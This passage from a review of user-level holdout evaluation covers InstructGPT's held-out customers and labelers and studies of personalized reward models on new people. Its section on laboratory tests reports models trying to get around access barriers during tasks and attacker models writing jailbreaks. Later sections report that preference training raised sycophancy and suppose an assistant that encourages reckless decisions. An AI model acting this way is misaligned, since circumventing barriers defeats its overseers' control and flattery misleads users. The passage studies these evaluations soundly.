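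Measuring accuracy at the 10th-percentile reviewer can change which method looks best. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) introduced a training method that had lower average accuracy than ordinary training but matched it at the 10th percentile. A low score on this measure does not prove that the model treats people differently, because the score partly reflects chance. If a model had a 70 percent chance of getting any review right, no matter who wrote it, its accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer would be only about 63 percent, because 75 reviews per person give a rough estimate.

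New users do not always lower accuracy. *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (2023) notes that on a similar *WILDS* dataset of Yelp reviews, accuracy is no lower for unfamiliar users than for familiar ones. In one of its own tests, the paper divided users into clusters, then trained on one cluster and tested on another. This tests how a model handles a different kind of user, which is harder than handling more people like those in training.

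A model can also learn patterns from the people in its training data that help it make predictions about new people. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) gave a model each new reviewer's review to judge, along with 20 of that reviewer's other reviews without their ratings. This raised both average and 10th-percentile accuracy, because the model had learned from the training reviewers how writing style relates to rating habits. As with personalized reward models, these scores don't apply to people with no other reviews to draw on.

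### Weak and strong generalization

Researchers who build recommender systems, such as those that suggest films, have names for the two kinds of test. Schnabel (2022), in *Where Do We Go From Here?*, uses "weak generalization" for performance on users and items that were in training, and "strong generalization" for performance on users who were not. Most studies test only weak generalization, which suits methods that learn a separate set of numbers for each user, because those methods have nothing stored for new users.

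Schnabel counted the people who rated their first item each day in five public datasets to see how often real systems get new users. New users appeared on at least 93.5 percent of days in all five. The Netflix data averaged 218.5 new users a day but only 8.4 new items, so new users were the more pressing problem there.

A recommender needs some of a new user's history to learn their taste, so tests of strong generalization usually give it part of that history and hide the rest. Schnabel recommends hiding the same number of items for every user, because common scores rise with the number hidden even when the recommendations are equally good. In a simulation, one such score was about four times higher for users with 20 hidden items than for users with one. Tests of personalized assistants have the same design and could face the same problem if they score each user's answers as a ranked list.

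A single split can also mislead. Schnabel compared two simple recommenders on five splits of the same film ratings. On the first split, one scored higher, 0.457 to 0.428, a statistically significant difference. On two of the other four, it scored slightly lower.

### Rotating the held-out groups

Grouped k-fold cross-validation repeats a group split so that every group is in the test set once. With 100 users and five folds, a developer puts 20 users and all their prompts into each fold, then trains five times, each time on four folds, and tests on the remaining one. A stratified version also tries to give each fold a similar share of each label, but this may be impossible. In Waseem and Hovy's data, only eight users wrote racist tweets and one of them wrote more than 90 percent of those tweets, so the fold with that user would hold nearly all of them. The scores from different folds are also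 not independent, because any two training sets share most of their users. As Baygin and colleagues point out, the spread between folds is therefore not a proper margin of error.

Leave-one-group-out cross-validation holds out a single group each time, so it needs one training run per group. It is most practical when there are a few large groups, such as hospitals or companies. An assistant with data from four companies would need four runs, each tested on the company left out. The developer can then see whether the assistant does much worse on one company's data, which an average would hide. The method gives only one result per group, however many items each group has. Baygin and colleagues note that 10,000 images from three medical centers provide only three tests of how well a model transfers to a new center. They advise reporting each center's result instead of a narrow margin of error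 calculated from the number of images.

Nested grouped cross-validation adds a second round of splitting for developers who need to choose settings. An outer loop holds out some users for testing. Within the remaining users, an inner loop holds out different groups in turn to compare the settings, and the developer retrains with the best one before testing on the outer group. If there are Kₒ outer folds, Kᵢ inner folds and L candidate settings, this takes

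Kₒ(KᵢL + 1)

training runs. Five outer folds, four inner folds and ten settings require 205. Baygin and colleagues stress that the inner loop must keep users together too. Otherwise it may favor settings that help the model recognize people. The outer score would still be an honest estimate for new users, but the developer might have chosen a worse model. The method is unnecessary if the settings are fixed in advance, or if a large group-level test set stays untouched until the end.

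### What applies to language models

Evaluators need to test on new people and check how much of the data comes from the most prolific contributors, whatever the size of the dataset. A large chat log can be spread as unevenly across people as the blood pressure data.

This check requires a record of who wrote what. Arango and colleagues asked the organizers of another hate-speech dataset which tweets came from the same users. The organizers declined because of privacy rules and because they believed detection should focus on language rather than users. Arango and colleagues suggest at least disclosing whether a large share of messages comes from the same people. Creators of an alignment dataset could publish the share of data from its top ten contributors, or replace names with random codes, although the text might still identify some people.

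Some of the large gaps in medical studies probably would not appear in ordinary preference data, because a patient usually has the same diagnosis in every recording, whereas a labeler's choices vary from prompt to prompt. The risk is greater when most of a person's examples share the same label, as they would for a misuse filter whose harmful training examples come from a few banned accounts.

The small-sample concerns raised in the dispute also matter less when a developer has many users. Holding out one of four patients removes a quarter of the people from training, whereas holding out 1,000 of 100,000 users removes only 1 percent and still provides a large test group. The developer therefore usually needs only one split, which avoids repeated training runs.

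Small samples remain a problem when splitting by labeler or organization. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 labelers, not many more than the 30 people in the smartphone experiment, and having them judge more answers would not change that. The result of a test that holds out five labelers would depend heavily on which five, so repeating the split with different people would show how much it varies.

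Little's concern about underfitting applies at any size if the held-out users differ from the rest. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) groups chat users by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent, because most individuals sent too few to train a model on. It then tests two models on the same group, one trained on prompts from that group and one on prompts from another. This helps because, like Geva and colleagues' experiment with question writers, it can separate hard prompts from unfamiliar ones. The same comparison works for locations, such as Tokyo and Paris.

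## What did the early test on held-out organizations and labelers show?

One of the best-known experiments in alignment used a group split. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues introduced InstructGPT, a family of models made by further training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on demonstrations and preference data. They tested it on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, and hired new labelers to judge some of the answers. People clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 on these prompts, but the experiment did not measure whether InstructGPT worked even better for the customers whose prompts were used in training.

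### Three rules for dividing the prompts

Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could try out models by hand. Ouyang and colleagues left out prompts that customers' finished products sent automatically. Consent was easier to get on the Playground, where a notice popped up whenever someone switched to an InstructGPT model. Prompts written by hand may be quite different from those sent by finished products, so the results apply most directly to Playground use.

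The researchers then applied three rules:

1. Remove prompts that share a long opening with another prompt.
2. Keep at most about 200 prompts from each customer.
3. Put all of a customer's prompts into training, validation or test.

The second rule kept a few busy customers from dominating the data. Customers supplied 26,584 of the prompts used to train the reward model, so 200 prompts would be less than 1 percent of the customer prompts.

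The paper is inconsistent about what counts as a customer. Its main text describes a limit of 200 prompts per user ID and a split by user ID, while its appendix describes a limit of roughly 200 per organization and a split by organization ID. Both terms most likely refer to a customer account, which could belong to a company or to one person. The March 2022 version says the test prompts came from "held-out customers", and the later conference version by Ouyang and colleagues says "held-out users" but reports the same results.

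If several people at one company used the Playground, a split by individual could put colleagues on opposite sides. A split by organization can also fail if a freelancer writes prompts for two clients, because that person may appear on both sides. The test probably held out whole organizations, since the appendix gives a specific reason for splitting that way.

### Why hold out whole organizations?

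According to the appendix, the reason is that the validation set then "contains different use cases than the training set". For example, holding out all messages from a hypothetical company called Northway Travel would keep messages about late journeys out of training unless another travel company sent similar requests.

Holding out organizations also handles shared templates that the check for long shared openings misses. That check works when the fixed part of a template comes first and is long enough. One of the paper's sample prompts instead starts with a news article and ends with "Tl;dr:", a request for a summary. If two colleagues use this template on different articles, their prompts have nothing in common at the start, but an organization-level holdout still keeps both prompts on the same side of the split.

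The check for long openings is more useful for templates that spread between companies. One likely example is a chatbot script that begins "The following is a conversation with an AI assistant", which is in the paper's sample prompts for both InstructGPT and GPT-3.

One customer may also have several accounts, such as an employee's own login and a shared one for testing. Splitting by organization keeps these accounts together if they share an organization ID, but it does not help if an employee signed up under a different ID.

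New organizations can bring familiar kinds of work, as when two retailers both want advertisements. Labelers sorted the reward model's prompts into ten broad categories, and 45.6 percent fell under "generation", which includes writing stories and advertisements. Training and validation prompts were also similar in how often they were ambiguous (about 8 percent of each) and how often they set explicit constraints on the answer (26.3 percent and 28.9 percent, respectively). The new customers therefore seem to have brought mostly new examples of familiar tasks.

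A test customer's use case could also have entered training indirectly. Before customers had a model that followed instructions, labelers wrote the training prompts themselves. They based some of these on uses that companies had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models, after another labeler had rewritten the descriptions as vague tasks to remove anything specific to the applicant. If one of those applicants was later in the test set, training could have included a loose imitation of its requests. Checking organization IDs would not reveal this, because labelers wrote the prompts.

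### Results on new customers' prompts

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85 percent of the time, plus or minus 3 points. Both have 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Labelers also preferred an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to the largest GPT-3.

GPT-3 had no training in following instructions, so the researchers also tested it with a few-shot prompt, an introduction with examples of the desired behavior. Two of them each spent an hour looking for the best introduction, and the team kept the one with the highest reward-model score on validation prompts. Labelers still preferred the largest InstructGPT model 71 percent of the time, plus or minus 4 points, over GPT-3 with this prompt.

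The test prompts may have favored InstructGPT because customers had written them for an earlier version of it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore ran another test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, again excluding customers whose prompts were used in training. Many of these prompts rely on GPT-3's tendency to continue a text. One of the paper's examples is a list of baby names with the third entry left blank. The results were similar, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before.

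Another comparison suggests that the ability to follow instructions carries over from one group of writers to another. The researchers trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN or T0, two public collections of language tasks, and compared these models with a version of GPT-3 trained only on InstructGPT's demonstrations. On requests from customers who had contributed no training data, the FLAN model won against it 29.8 percent of the time and the T0 model 26.8 percent. The model trained on demonstrations did better even though it had learned from only 12,725 prompts, 89 percent of them written by labelers.

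### New people judge the answers

In most of these tests, the judges were labelers whose work had trained the model. To see whether other people agreed with them, Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group who had supplied no training data. Both groups came from Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company.

The original labelers had passed a screening test that measured how well they recognized and handled sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers. The new labelers took no such test, so they could have had quite different standards. Yet they ranked the models similarly and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. They judged answers to new customers' prompts, so this test combined new users with new labelers.

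The new labelers also agreed with one another more often, 77.3 ± 1.3 percent of the time compared with 72.6 ± 1.5 percent for the original labelers. But these rates measure agreement only within each group. If one group all liked short answers and the other all liked long ones, both would have high agreement rates and still disagree with each other. The similar rankings are therefore better evidence that the groups had similar standards.

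Even the rankings are a rough test of taste, because GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task, and differences in taste matter more when both answers are reasonable. In one example that the researchers selected, a user asks in French for a short story about a time-traveling frog. GPT-3 responds with more story assignments, while InstructGPT begins the story. People who like short answers and people who like long ones would probably both choose the story.

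The instructions may also have made the two groups' judgements more alike. The researchers told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The original labelers therefore judged by somewhat different standards from those InstructGPT had learned, which could have reduced any advantage it had with them.

### Reward models and held-out labelers

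In a second experiment, Ouyang and colleagues tested individual choices using the grouped cross-validation described earlier. They divided the original labelers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data and held out each group in turn. They did this with three random starting points, training 15 reward models in all.

The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent (±0.4) of choices by labelers in the training groups and 69.6 percent (±0.9) of choices by held-out labelers. Both figures are validation accuracies, which suggests that the models were not trained on either set of choices. If so, the 2.8-point difference is a participation gap for labelers.

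Guessing would be right half the time, so the models' advantage over guessing fell by one eighth, from 22.4 to 19.6 points. The loss is modest, but it means the models had learned something about their particular labelers.

No reward model could predict every choice, because the labelers disagreed with one another. Suppose that in every comparison, a share p of labelers prefers the more popular answer. Two labelers chosen at random then agree with probability

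p² + (1 − p)².

Setting this equal to the observed 72.6 percent gives p ≈ 0.84, so a model that always picked the more popular answer would be right 84 percent of the time. If labelers were instead unanimous on some comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, that model would be right about 73 percent of the time. The highest achievable accuracy is probably between these figures, assuming these comparisons were typical, so 69.6 percent on new labelers is better than it may look.

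The held-out labelers were much like the others because they had passed the same screening test, followed the same instructions and could ask the researchers questions in the same chat room. The gap could be larger for people without that shared preparation. The experiment did not hold out customers, so prompts from one customer could appear in both training and test data. The same comparison could rarely appear in both, because only one labeler judged most comparisons.

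Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their models "aren't simply overfitting" to the training labelers' preferences. The two experiments support that conclusion, since InstructGPT's advantage did not depend on who was judging. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), adds that more work is needed on broader groups of users and on requests where people disagree about the right response.

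### The missing comparison

The researchers tested new customers with both groups of labelers, but they did not report a matching test for the customers in the training data:

| | Original labelers | New labelers |
|---|---|---|
| **New prompts from training customers** | Not reported | Not reported |
| **Prompts from new customers** | InstructGPT preferred to GPT-3 85% of the time | InstructGPT preferred at about the same rate |

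Without the first row, nobody can calculate the participation gap for customers. The published figures are consistent with either no gap or a 10-point gap.

Their split could not supply results for the first row, because it put all of a training customer's eligible prompts into training. The prompts they discarded under the 200-prompt limit could have helped, but only for the busiest customers. A three-way split would have supplied those results. Even then, a test with the same 3-point margin could have reliably detected only gaps larger than about 4 points, because the uncertainty in both win rates affects the difference.

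The new customers were also not a random sample of the people who might use a language model. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the sample toward the company's networks. More than 96 percent of the data was in English. The test therefore shows only that InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 for other early customers.

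Labelers, rather than the customers, judged the answers. They had to guess what each customer wanted using only the prompt, without knowing where the answer would appear.

### What laboratories hold out now

Public examples of laboratories testing on held-out customers are hard to find after 2022, and recent safety tests hold out other things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which AI models write jailbreaks for other models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, which resembles holding out a user. GPT-6 Astra refused most of the attacks, but a combined refusal rate does not show whether the unfamiliar attacker was more successful. Comparing the refusal rates for the two halves would give a participation gap for attackers.

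OpenAI also built some of the tests after Astra's training had ended. In one, a model encounters a barrier during a task, such as an error message denying access. Astra tried to get around it in 19 percent of trials, compared with 64 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could not have trained on these tests, but because OpenAI produced both the training and the tests, the two may share assumptions about what a barrier looks like.

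The system card's closest evidence on differences between organizations is a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. In it, Astra received about 53 percent fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehavior. OpenAI cautions that the results don't directly measure safety for outside customers, because those customers use the model differently. All the tasks come from one organization, so adding more of them would not show how much results vary between organizations.

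OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* uses a new model to replay real conversations. This is a user-level holdout only if the people in those conversations supplied no training data.

Businesses whose data stays out of training by default already meet that condition. They could serve as an organization-level holdout without further splitting, but a laboratory would need permission to use their prompts even for testing.

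## Do preference models and assistants work for people who supplied no training data?

Reward models appear to work about as well for new people as for those who supplied their training data, at least when both groups come from the same study. Studies from 2025 and 2026 test this in three ways:

- They train one reward model for everyone and measure how well it predicts new people's choices.
- They give a personalized model a few of a new person's choices and measure how well it predicts the rest.
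- They let people talk to the finished assistant and measure how it treats them.

A good result on one test does not guarantee a good result on another. For example, a reward model might predict new users' choices well and still make an assistant more flattering, because many of those users choose flattering answers.

### One reward model for everyone

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, used Community Alignment, a collection of choices between chatbot answers by people in five countries. They divided 941 people with at least 100 comparisons each into two halves, fitted a shared scoring rule to each half, and used both rules to predict new choices by the second half. The rule fitted to the second half was right 67.2 percent of the time, and the rule fitted to the first half was right 67.0 percent of the time.

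The participation gap was therefore about 0.2 points. Both rules had to predict the same choices, so the result can't be due to one group being easier to predict. If anything, the test favored the known users, because the researchers held out single turns, and the rule fitted to those users had probably learned from other turns of the same conversations.

However, the scoring rule could learn little about individuals because the researchers didn't retrain the whole model. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward, represented each answer as 4,096 numbers, and they fitted only the weight given to each number. Full retraining might pick up more personal habits and produce a larger gap.

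*PEBS* (2026), a study of how to calibrate reward models, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on data from 1,113 people in PRISM, the collection of rated chatbot conversations. The model correctly predicted 64.0 percent of choices by 278 others. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a rule to PRISM that correctly predicted 63.3 percent of new choices by people in its training data. The two figures come from different models and different comparisons, so the difference between them is not a participation gap.

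People from a different study are harder to predict. When Eldagla and colleagues applied their PRISM rule to Community Alignment, it was right 59.8 percent of the time, compared with 70.5 percent for a rule fitted to Community Alignment. Skywork-Reward without any further training was right 63.6 percent of the time, so training on PRISM made the predictions worse. Unfamiliar people may not be the main reason, because the answers also differ. 21 language models wrote the answers to PRISM's opening prompts, while a single model wrote all four answers to each Community Alignment prompt.

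### Which new people are hard to predict?

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for choices that a reward model can predict only after training on them. For each of the two datasets, they trained 25 small reward models and left a random fifth of the users out of each one. Every comparison was therefore in the training data of 20 models and missing from that of five. They then calculated

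memorization = average P(user in training) − average P(user absent),

where P is the probability that a model gives to the answer the person chose. If the 20 models give it 0.9 on average and the other five give it 0.6, memorization is 0.3. This figure combines the out-of-sample gap and the participation gap, because the first average covers training items instead of new items by the same people.

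In most comparisons, the models gave the person's chosen answer a high probability whether or not that person had supplied training data. The exceptions in PRISM included cases where the person had chosen a very short answer or a refusal. For new users, the models relied on a general rule that people like long answers that do what the prompt asks. Such a model will tend to undervalue a refusal that a new user would have preferred, which is a safety concern.

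In PRISM, the models gave higher probabilities to strong preferences than to mild ones for people who were in the training data. For people who weren't, the strength of the preference made almost no difference except at the extremes.

In Community Alignment, people with at most a secondary education were much harder to predict when they were absent from training. Nearly all of them joined in a second recruitment round, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or topics, and conclude that the models had memorized something about the recruitment round. Their evidence is a statistical association, so it does not show what the models memorized.

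A random user-level holdout leaves most members of such a group in the training data. Leaving all of them out would be a harder test, and Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on held-out groups of users. Country is one natural way to group users, since PRISM covers 75 countries. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) adapts reward models to seven countries, including Chile and South Africa, but trains on preferences from each one. To find out how a model handles an unfamiliar country, a developer would have to train it without any Chileans' choices, for example, and then test it on those choices.

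### How LoRe adapts to a new person

A personalized reward model can give two people different scores for the same answer. *LoRe* does this with a small set of reward functions that all users share, called a basis. The score that user u gives to answer y to prompt x is

r_u(x, y) = w₁R₁(x, y) + w₂R₂(x, y) + … + w_B R_B(x, y).

Each R is one of the B shared functions, and each user has their own weights w, which are non-negative and add up to 1.

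Suppose one function rewards detail and another rewards brevity. A long answer scores 3 for detail and 1 for brevity, and a short answer scores 1 and 4. Rosa, who likes long answers, has weights of 0.8 for detail and 0.2 for brevity, so her scores are 2.6 for the long answer and 1.6 for the short one. Tom's weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so his scores are 1.4 and 3.4. Under the usual scoring rule, Rosa has a 73 percent chance of choosing the long answer, and Tom has an 88 percent chance of choosing the short one. In practice, the method learns the functions from people's choices, so nobody names them in advance.

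As in Shenfeld and colleagues' system, a new user's weights are estimated from a few of that person's choices and tested on that person's other choices. The shared functions stay frozen while the weights are estimated.

The table gives the published accuracies in percent. The shared model has no personal weights. PersonalLLM contains simulated users, and the researchers varied how similar the users' tastes were. In Reddit TLDR, paid labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts.

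| Dataset | Known and new users | Choices per known user | Choices per new user | Shared model, known / new | LoRe, known / new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | 1,000 and 1,000 | 45 | 9 | 86.3 / 86.4 | 94.3 / 93.3 |
| PersonalLLM, moderately diverse | 1,000 and 1,000 | 45 | 9 | 87.8 / 87.2 | 94.6 / 93.6 |
| PersonalLLM, nearly uniform | 1,000 and 1,000 | 45 | 9 | 93.2 / 93.1 | 96.0 / 96.1 |
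| Reddit TLDR | 20 and 20 | 100 | 50 | 60.0 / 60.0 | 65.0 / 66.2 |
| Reddit TLDR, more training data | 20 and 20 | 150 | 50 | 63.2 / 64.3 | 66.2 / 66.7 |
| PRISM | 643 and 643 | about 4 | about 4 | 64.0 / 61.0 | 71.0 / 71.0 |

LoRe's accuracy is never more than 1 point lower for new users than for known users. The PRISM result is the most striking, because the method seems to learn a new user's preferences from about four choices.

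Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in the code released with *LoRe*. When preparing the PRISM data, the code stored each chosen answer as ordinary text and each rejected answer as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the chosen answer from this formatting alone. After they fixed the bug, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, no better than Skywork-Reward without personalization. The LoRe team told them privately that the bug had affected the published accuracies. The published PRISM accuracy was 71 percent rather than 98, so it is unclear how much the bug added to it.

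Splitting by user could not have revealed this leak. Brackets identify the rejected answer no matter who is judging, so they help equally with known and new users. This may be why LoRe's two PRISM scores were identical.

### How many people, and how many choices from each?

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) proposed nearly the same design at about the same time. They call the shared functions reward features. The weights on these features can be negative, so one feature can represent two people with opposite tastes. They also retrained the whole language model to find the features, whereas the LoRe experiments kept the pretrained model fixed.

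They derived a limit on how far a model's average loss on the whole population, L, can be from its average loss on the training data, L_train. Suppose K raters each judge m pairs of answers. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

|L − L_train| ≤ (1/3K) · [ g + √( g² + 18gK(A/m + B) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ).

The loss runs from 0 to 1. A measures how much the loss varies among one rater's choices, and B measures how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. When the population loss is the larger of the two losses on the left, their difference is the out-of-sample gap plus the participation gap. As in Hu and colleagues' limit for federated learning, adding raters shrinks every term, while collecting more choices per rater shrinks only one, here the term with A.

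The table shows the limit for A = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, which are invented values.

| Raters | Choices per rater | Total choices | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.042 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.003 |

For a fixed number of choices, the limit is lowest when each choice comes from a different rater. A personalized model probably can't be trained on strictly one choice per rater, since that gives little evidence about which tastes go together.

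This formula applies to a model fixed before anyone sees the data. Barreto and colleagues also derive a version for a model chosen by training, which adds a term that grows with the number of models training could have produced. A personalized design allows more possible models, so it can need more data than a shared one. The extra data may be worth collecting if people disagree, because the personalized model can then achieve a lower loss than any shared model, but it brings no benefit if everyone agrees.

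To test the design, Barreto and colleagues invented raters for UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with several AI answers each. They measured 13 features of each answer, such as its length and number of adverbs, and made each rater like or dislike each feature, which allows 2¹³ (8,192) different raters. They trained a small language model on the choices of some raters and tested it on 500 other raters, using prompts not in the training data.

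After adapting to ten choices by a new rater, the model correctly predicted about 70 percent of that rater's other choices. Accuracy rose with the number of training raters, as the theory suggests. Two general-purpose models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the same ten choices in their prompts. Adapting only the last layer of an ordinary reward model did not help either. That model had learned its features without information about who made each choice, and those features apparently could not represent the differences between raters.

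In a second experiment, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as the raters. They trained on all but one, adapted to the one left out using 50 of its choices, and repeated this for each reward model. Their design matched or beat the shared model in most cases. But they kept only comparisons on which at least three of the eight or ten reward models disagreed with the majority, which favors personalization. The advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary prompts, where raters agree more often.

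### What a combined score can hide

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested a reward model that adjusts some of its internal settings based on four of a user's past choices. They trained it on 100 simulated users from PersonalLLM. The test had 1,000 comparisons by those users and 1,000 by 20 new ones, but the study reports only the combined accuracy, which was 61.3 percent for the smaller of two versions of the model.

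That figure could mean the model is right 61.3 percent of the time for both groups, or 70 percent for known users and 52.5 percent for new ones, which is barely better than guessing. Its 3-point lead over the strongest rival could come entirely from known users.

In the PRISM results published in *LoRe*, averaging the scores for known and new users changes which method looks better. PAL, one of the rival methods, scored 70.8 percent for known users and 59.0 percent for new ones, while the shared model scored 64.0 and 61.0 percent. PAL has the higher average, 64.9 to 62.5 percent, although the shared model did better for new users. The bug makes these figures doubtful, but the same reversal could occur with correct ones.

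Wang and colleagues also ran two tests on UltraFeedback with new prompts but the same simulated users as in training. The first has two users, one who always prefers the more helpful answer and one who always prefers the more honest answer. The second adds a user who favors instruction following and another who favors truthfulness.

In the two-user test, a standard personalized model that reads past choices in its prompt was right 97.1 percent of the time on training data and 53.3 percent on test data. The users were the same in both, so the entire 44-point drop is an out-of-sample gap caused by new prompts.

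Wang and colleagues tested whether the models were learning people's tastes by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a user's past choices. The history then described someone with the opposite taste, so a correct prediction should have flipped. On average, the standard model flipped only 14 percent of its correct predictions, while the new method flipped 78 percent. The check can also help with new users, because if swapping the labels changes nothing, a good score for them can't be due to the model learning what they like.

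### Why simulated users can be too easy

PersonalLLM simulates each user as a weighted mix of ten existing reward models, and the mix determines which answer that user prefers. Known and new users therefore differ only in their weights. *LoRe* assumes that every person's preferences are a weighted mix of shared functions, which is exactly how PersonalLLM generates its users' preferences.

New users may also be near-copies of known ones. In the "very diverse" setting, almost every user follows only one of the ten reward models, so with 1,000 known users, a new user has roughly 100 near-copies in the training data. The invented raters in Barreto and colleagues' study can also be identical. If each rater has a 90 percent chance of liking each of the 13 features, about a quarter like all 13. A small participation gap among such users is weak evidence about the gap for real new users. Synthetic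 clients in federated learning could similarly hide the gap between real writers.

A language model can also play a particular person. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X*. They invited PRISM participants back to compare four assistants, then had GPT-4o play each participant using the person's demographic details and written descriptions of their values and of how they wanted an AI to behave.

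| Who predicted the person's favorite assistant | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after holding its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own separate ratings | 68.8% |

GPT-4o's choices gave nearly the same overall ranking of the assistants as people's choices did. Simulated users may therefore be good enough to find the assistant that most people prefer. They are much less useful for testing whether a personalized model suits a particular new person.

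### Do personal weights help with real people?

Eldagla and colleagues measured how much a reward model's predictions improve when the model is given the user's identity. Their method splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. They predicted a person's new choices with three scoring rules: one fitted to that person, one fitted to the whole population and one fitted to another person chosen at random.

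For simulated users with strong opposing tastes, a person's own rule was on average 40 points more accurate than someone else's. On one split of this data, the population rule was right 52 percent of the time and the person's own rule 91 percent. For real people, the advantage of a person's own rule over someone else's was about zero in both PRISM and Community Alignment. Removing the personal part of the weights changed accuracy in Community Alignment by less than 0.1 points. Even people with more than 250 comparisons gained nothing from the personal part.

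The researchers also tried adapting to new people by fitting the shared part to 140 people in Community Alignment and then learning personal weights for 60 others.

| Choices from each new user | Shared rule | After adapting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Adapting never helped, and with five or ten choices it lowered accuracy by more than a point, although results varied between runs. The shared rule still beat Skywork-Reward by 2.9 points for these new users and, in separate runs, by 3.0 points for known users, which again suggests a very small participation gap.

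A lack of data does not fully explain the result. Eldagla and colleagues gave two groups of users in the PRISM data opposite artificial preferences. With 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent, so the method can detect a strong preference with that much data, though it could still miss a weak one.

It could also miss tastes that Skywork-Reward does not represent. The planted taste was a pattern in the numbers that Skywork-Reward produces, but a real person might care about something those numbers leave out. Barreto and colleagues tried to adapt the last layer of an ordinary reward model and failed, which suggests the same problem. Repeating the test on real people with a fully retrained model would show whether better features help.

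In *Diverging Preferences*, labelers disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of the comparisons in one dataset and 24 percent in another, often because of length or format. In about a fifth of the disagreements the researchers examined, the prompt was unclear and each answer fitted a different reading of it. A person's preferences may also change with the task. Someone might want a long answer about a visa application and a short one about a football score, and a single set of personal weights would not easily capture both.

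A shared model can perform poorly even when the participation gap is small. In Community Alignment, the shared model was wrong about a third of the time for both known and new users.

### How finished assistants treat people

Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of PRISM's 1,500 participants about two years after the original study. Each person talked to four assistants without knowing which was which. One was Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. Two were versions of it trained further on PRISM. The first of these learned from everyone's choices together, and the second also learned a profile of each user. The last assistant was a Llama model whose prompt included a description of the user.

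| Assistant | First answer chosen as best | Rating compared with the original (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM, with user profiles | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on PRISM, same for everyone | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | |
| Prompt with a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Every participant had rated answers for PRISM, so this experiment tests known users in new conversations. It can't measure a participation gap because it includes no newcomers. InstructGPT's early test covered only new customers, so neither experiment compares the two groups.

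The personal profiles added only about 1.5 points to the ratings, so most of the improvement came from training on everyone's choices. This makes it more likely that new users would benefit too. Kirk and colleagues could check this by recruiting people who had never taken part in PRISM. These newcomers could try all four assistants, because the assistant with profiles already has a generic profile for new users.

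Training on PRISM also raised the two assistants' scores from an automated grader, by 0.50 points on a 10-point scale for sycophancy (agreeing too readily or flattering the user) and by 0.63 points for relationship-seeking (such as presenting themselves as a friend or claiming shared experiences). Participants tended to rate responses with these traits higher. After accounting for length and other traits, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher.

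These are averages, so they don't show whether some people received more flattery than others. New users would probably see the same behavior, because the training changed the model itself as well as the personal profiles. Someone who dislikes flattery could then receive more of it because earlier users had rewarded it.

Refusals could suit some new users and annoy others. In one dataset in *Diverging Preferences*, about 5 percent of the disagreements examined were over whether to refuse, and 20 percent involved two different ways of refusing. An assistant that always refuses in the same way can't satisfy everyone, even if it works equally well on average for known and new users.

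A serious problem might affect only a few people. Suppose an assistant trained on thumbs-up ratings learns to encourage reckless decisions, but only for users who show they want encouragement. If 2 percent of users are in this group, a test with 100 randomly chosen new users has a 13 percent chance of including none of them. With 300 new users, the chance falls to 0.2 percent.

A developer who looks only at the participation gap could miss the problem even with a large test. The assistant's behavior depends on the type of person it is talking to, not on whether that person supplied training data, so it would treat 2 percent of known users and 2 percent of new users equally badly, and the gap would be zero. To find the problem, the developer would have to check each user's results and read the conversations of the users with the worst ones.

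## How often do alignment papers report user-level splits?

No published survey appears to count how often alignment papers hold out users. In a sample of 18 papers from 2024 to 2026, six did, all of them on simulated users or personalization. None of the ten papers on general preference training or safety held out users, in several cases because their data has no record of who wrote what. The sample shows a range of practices, but its counts are not an estimate of the rate across the field.

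### Surveys of neighboring fields

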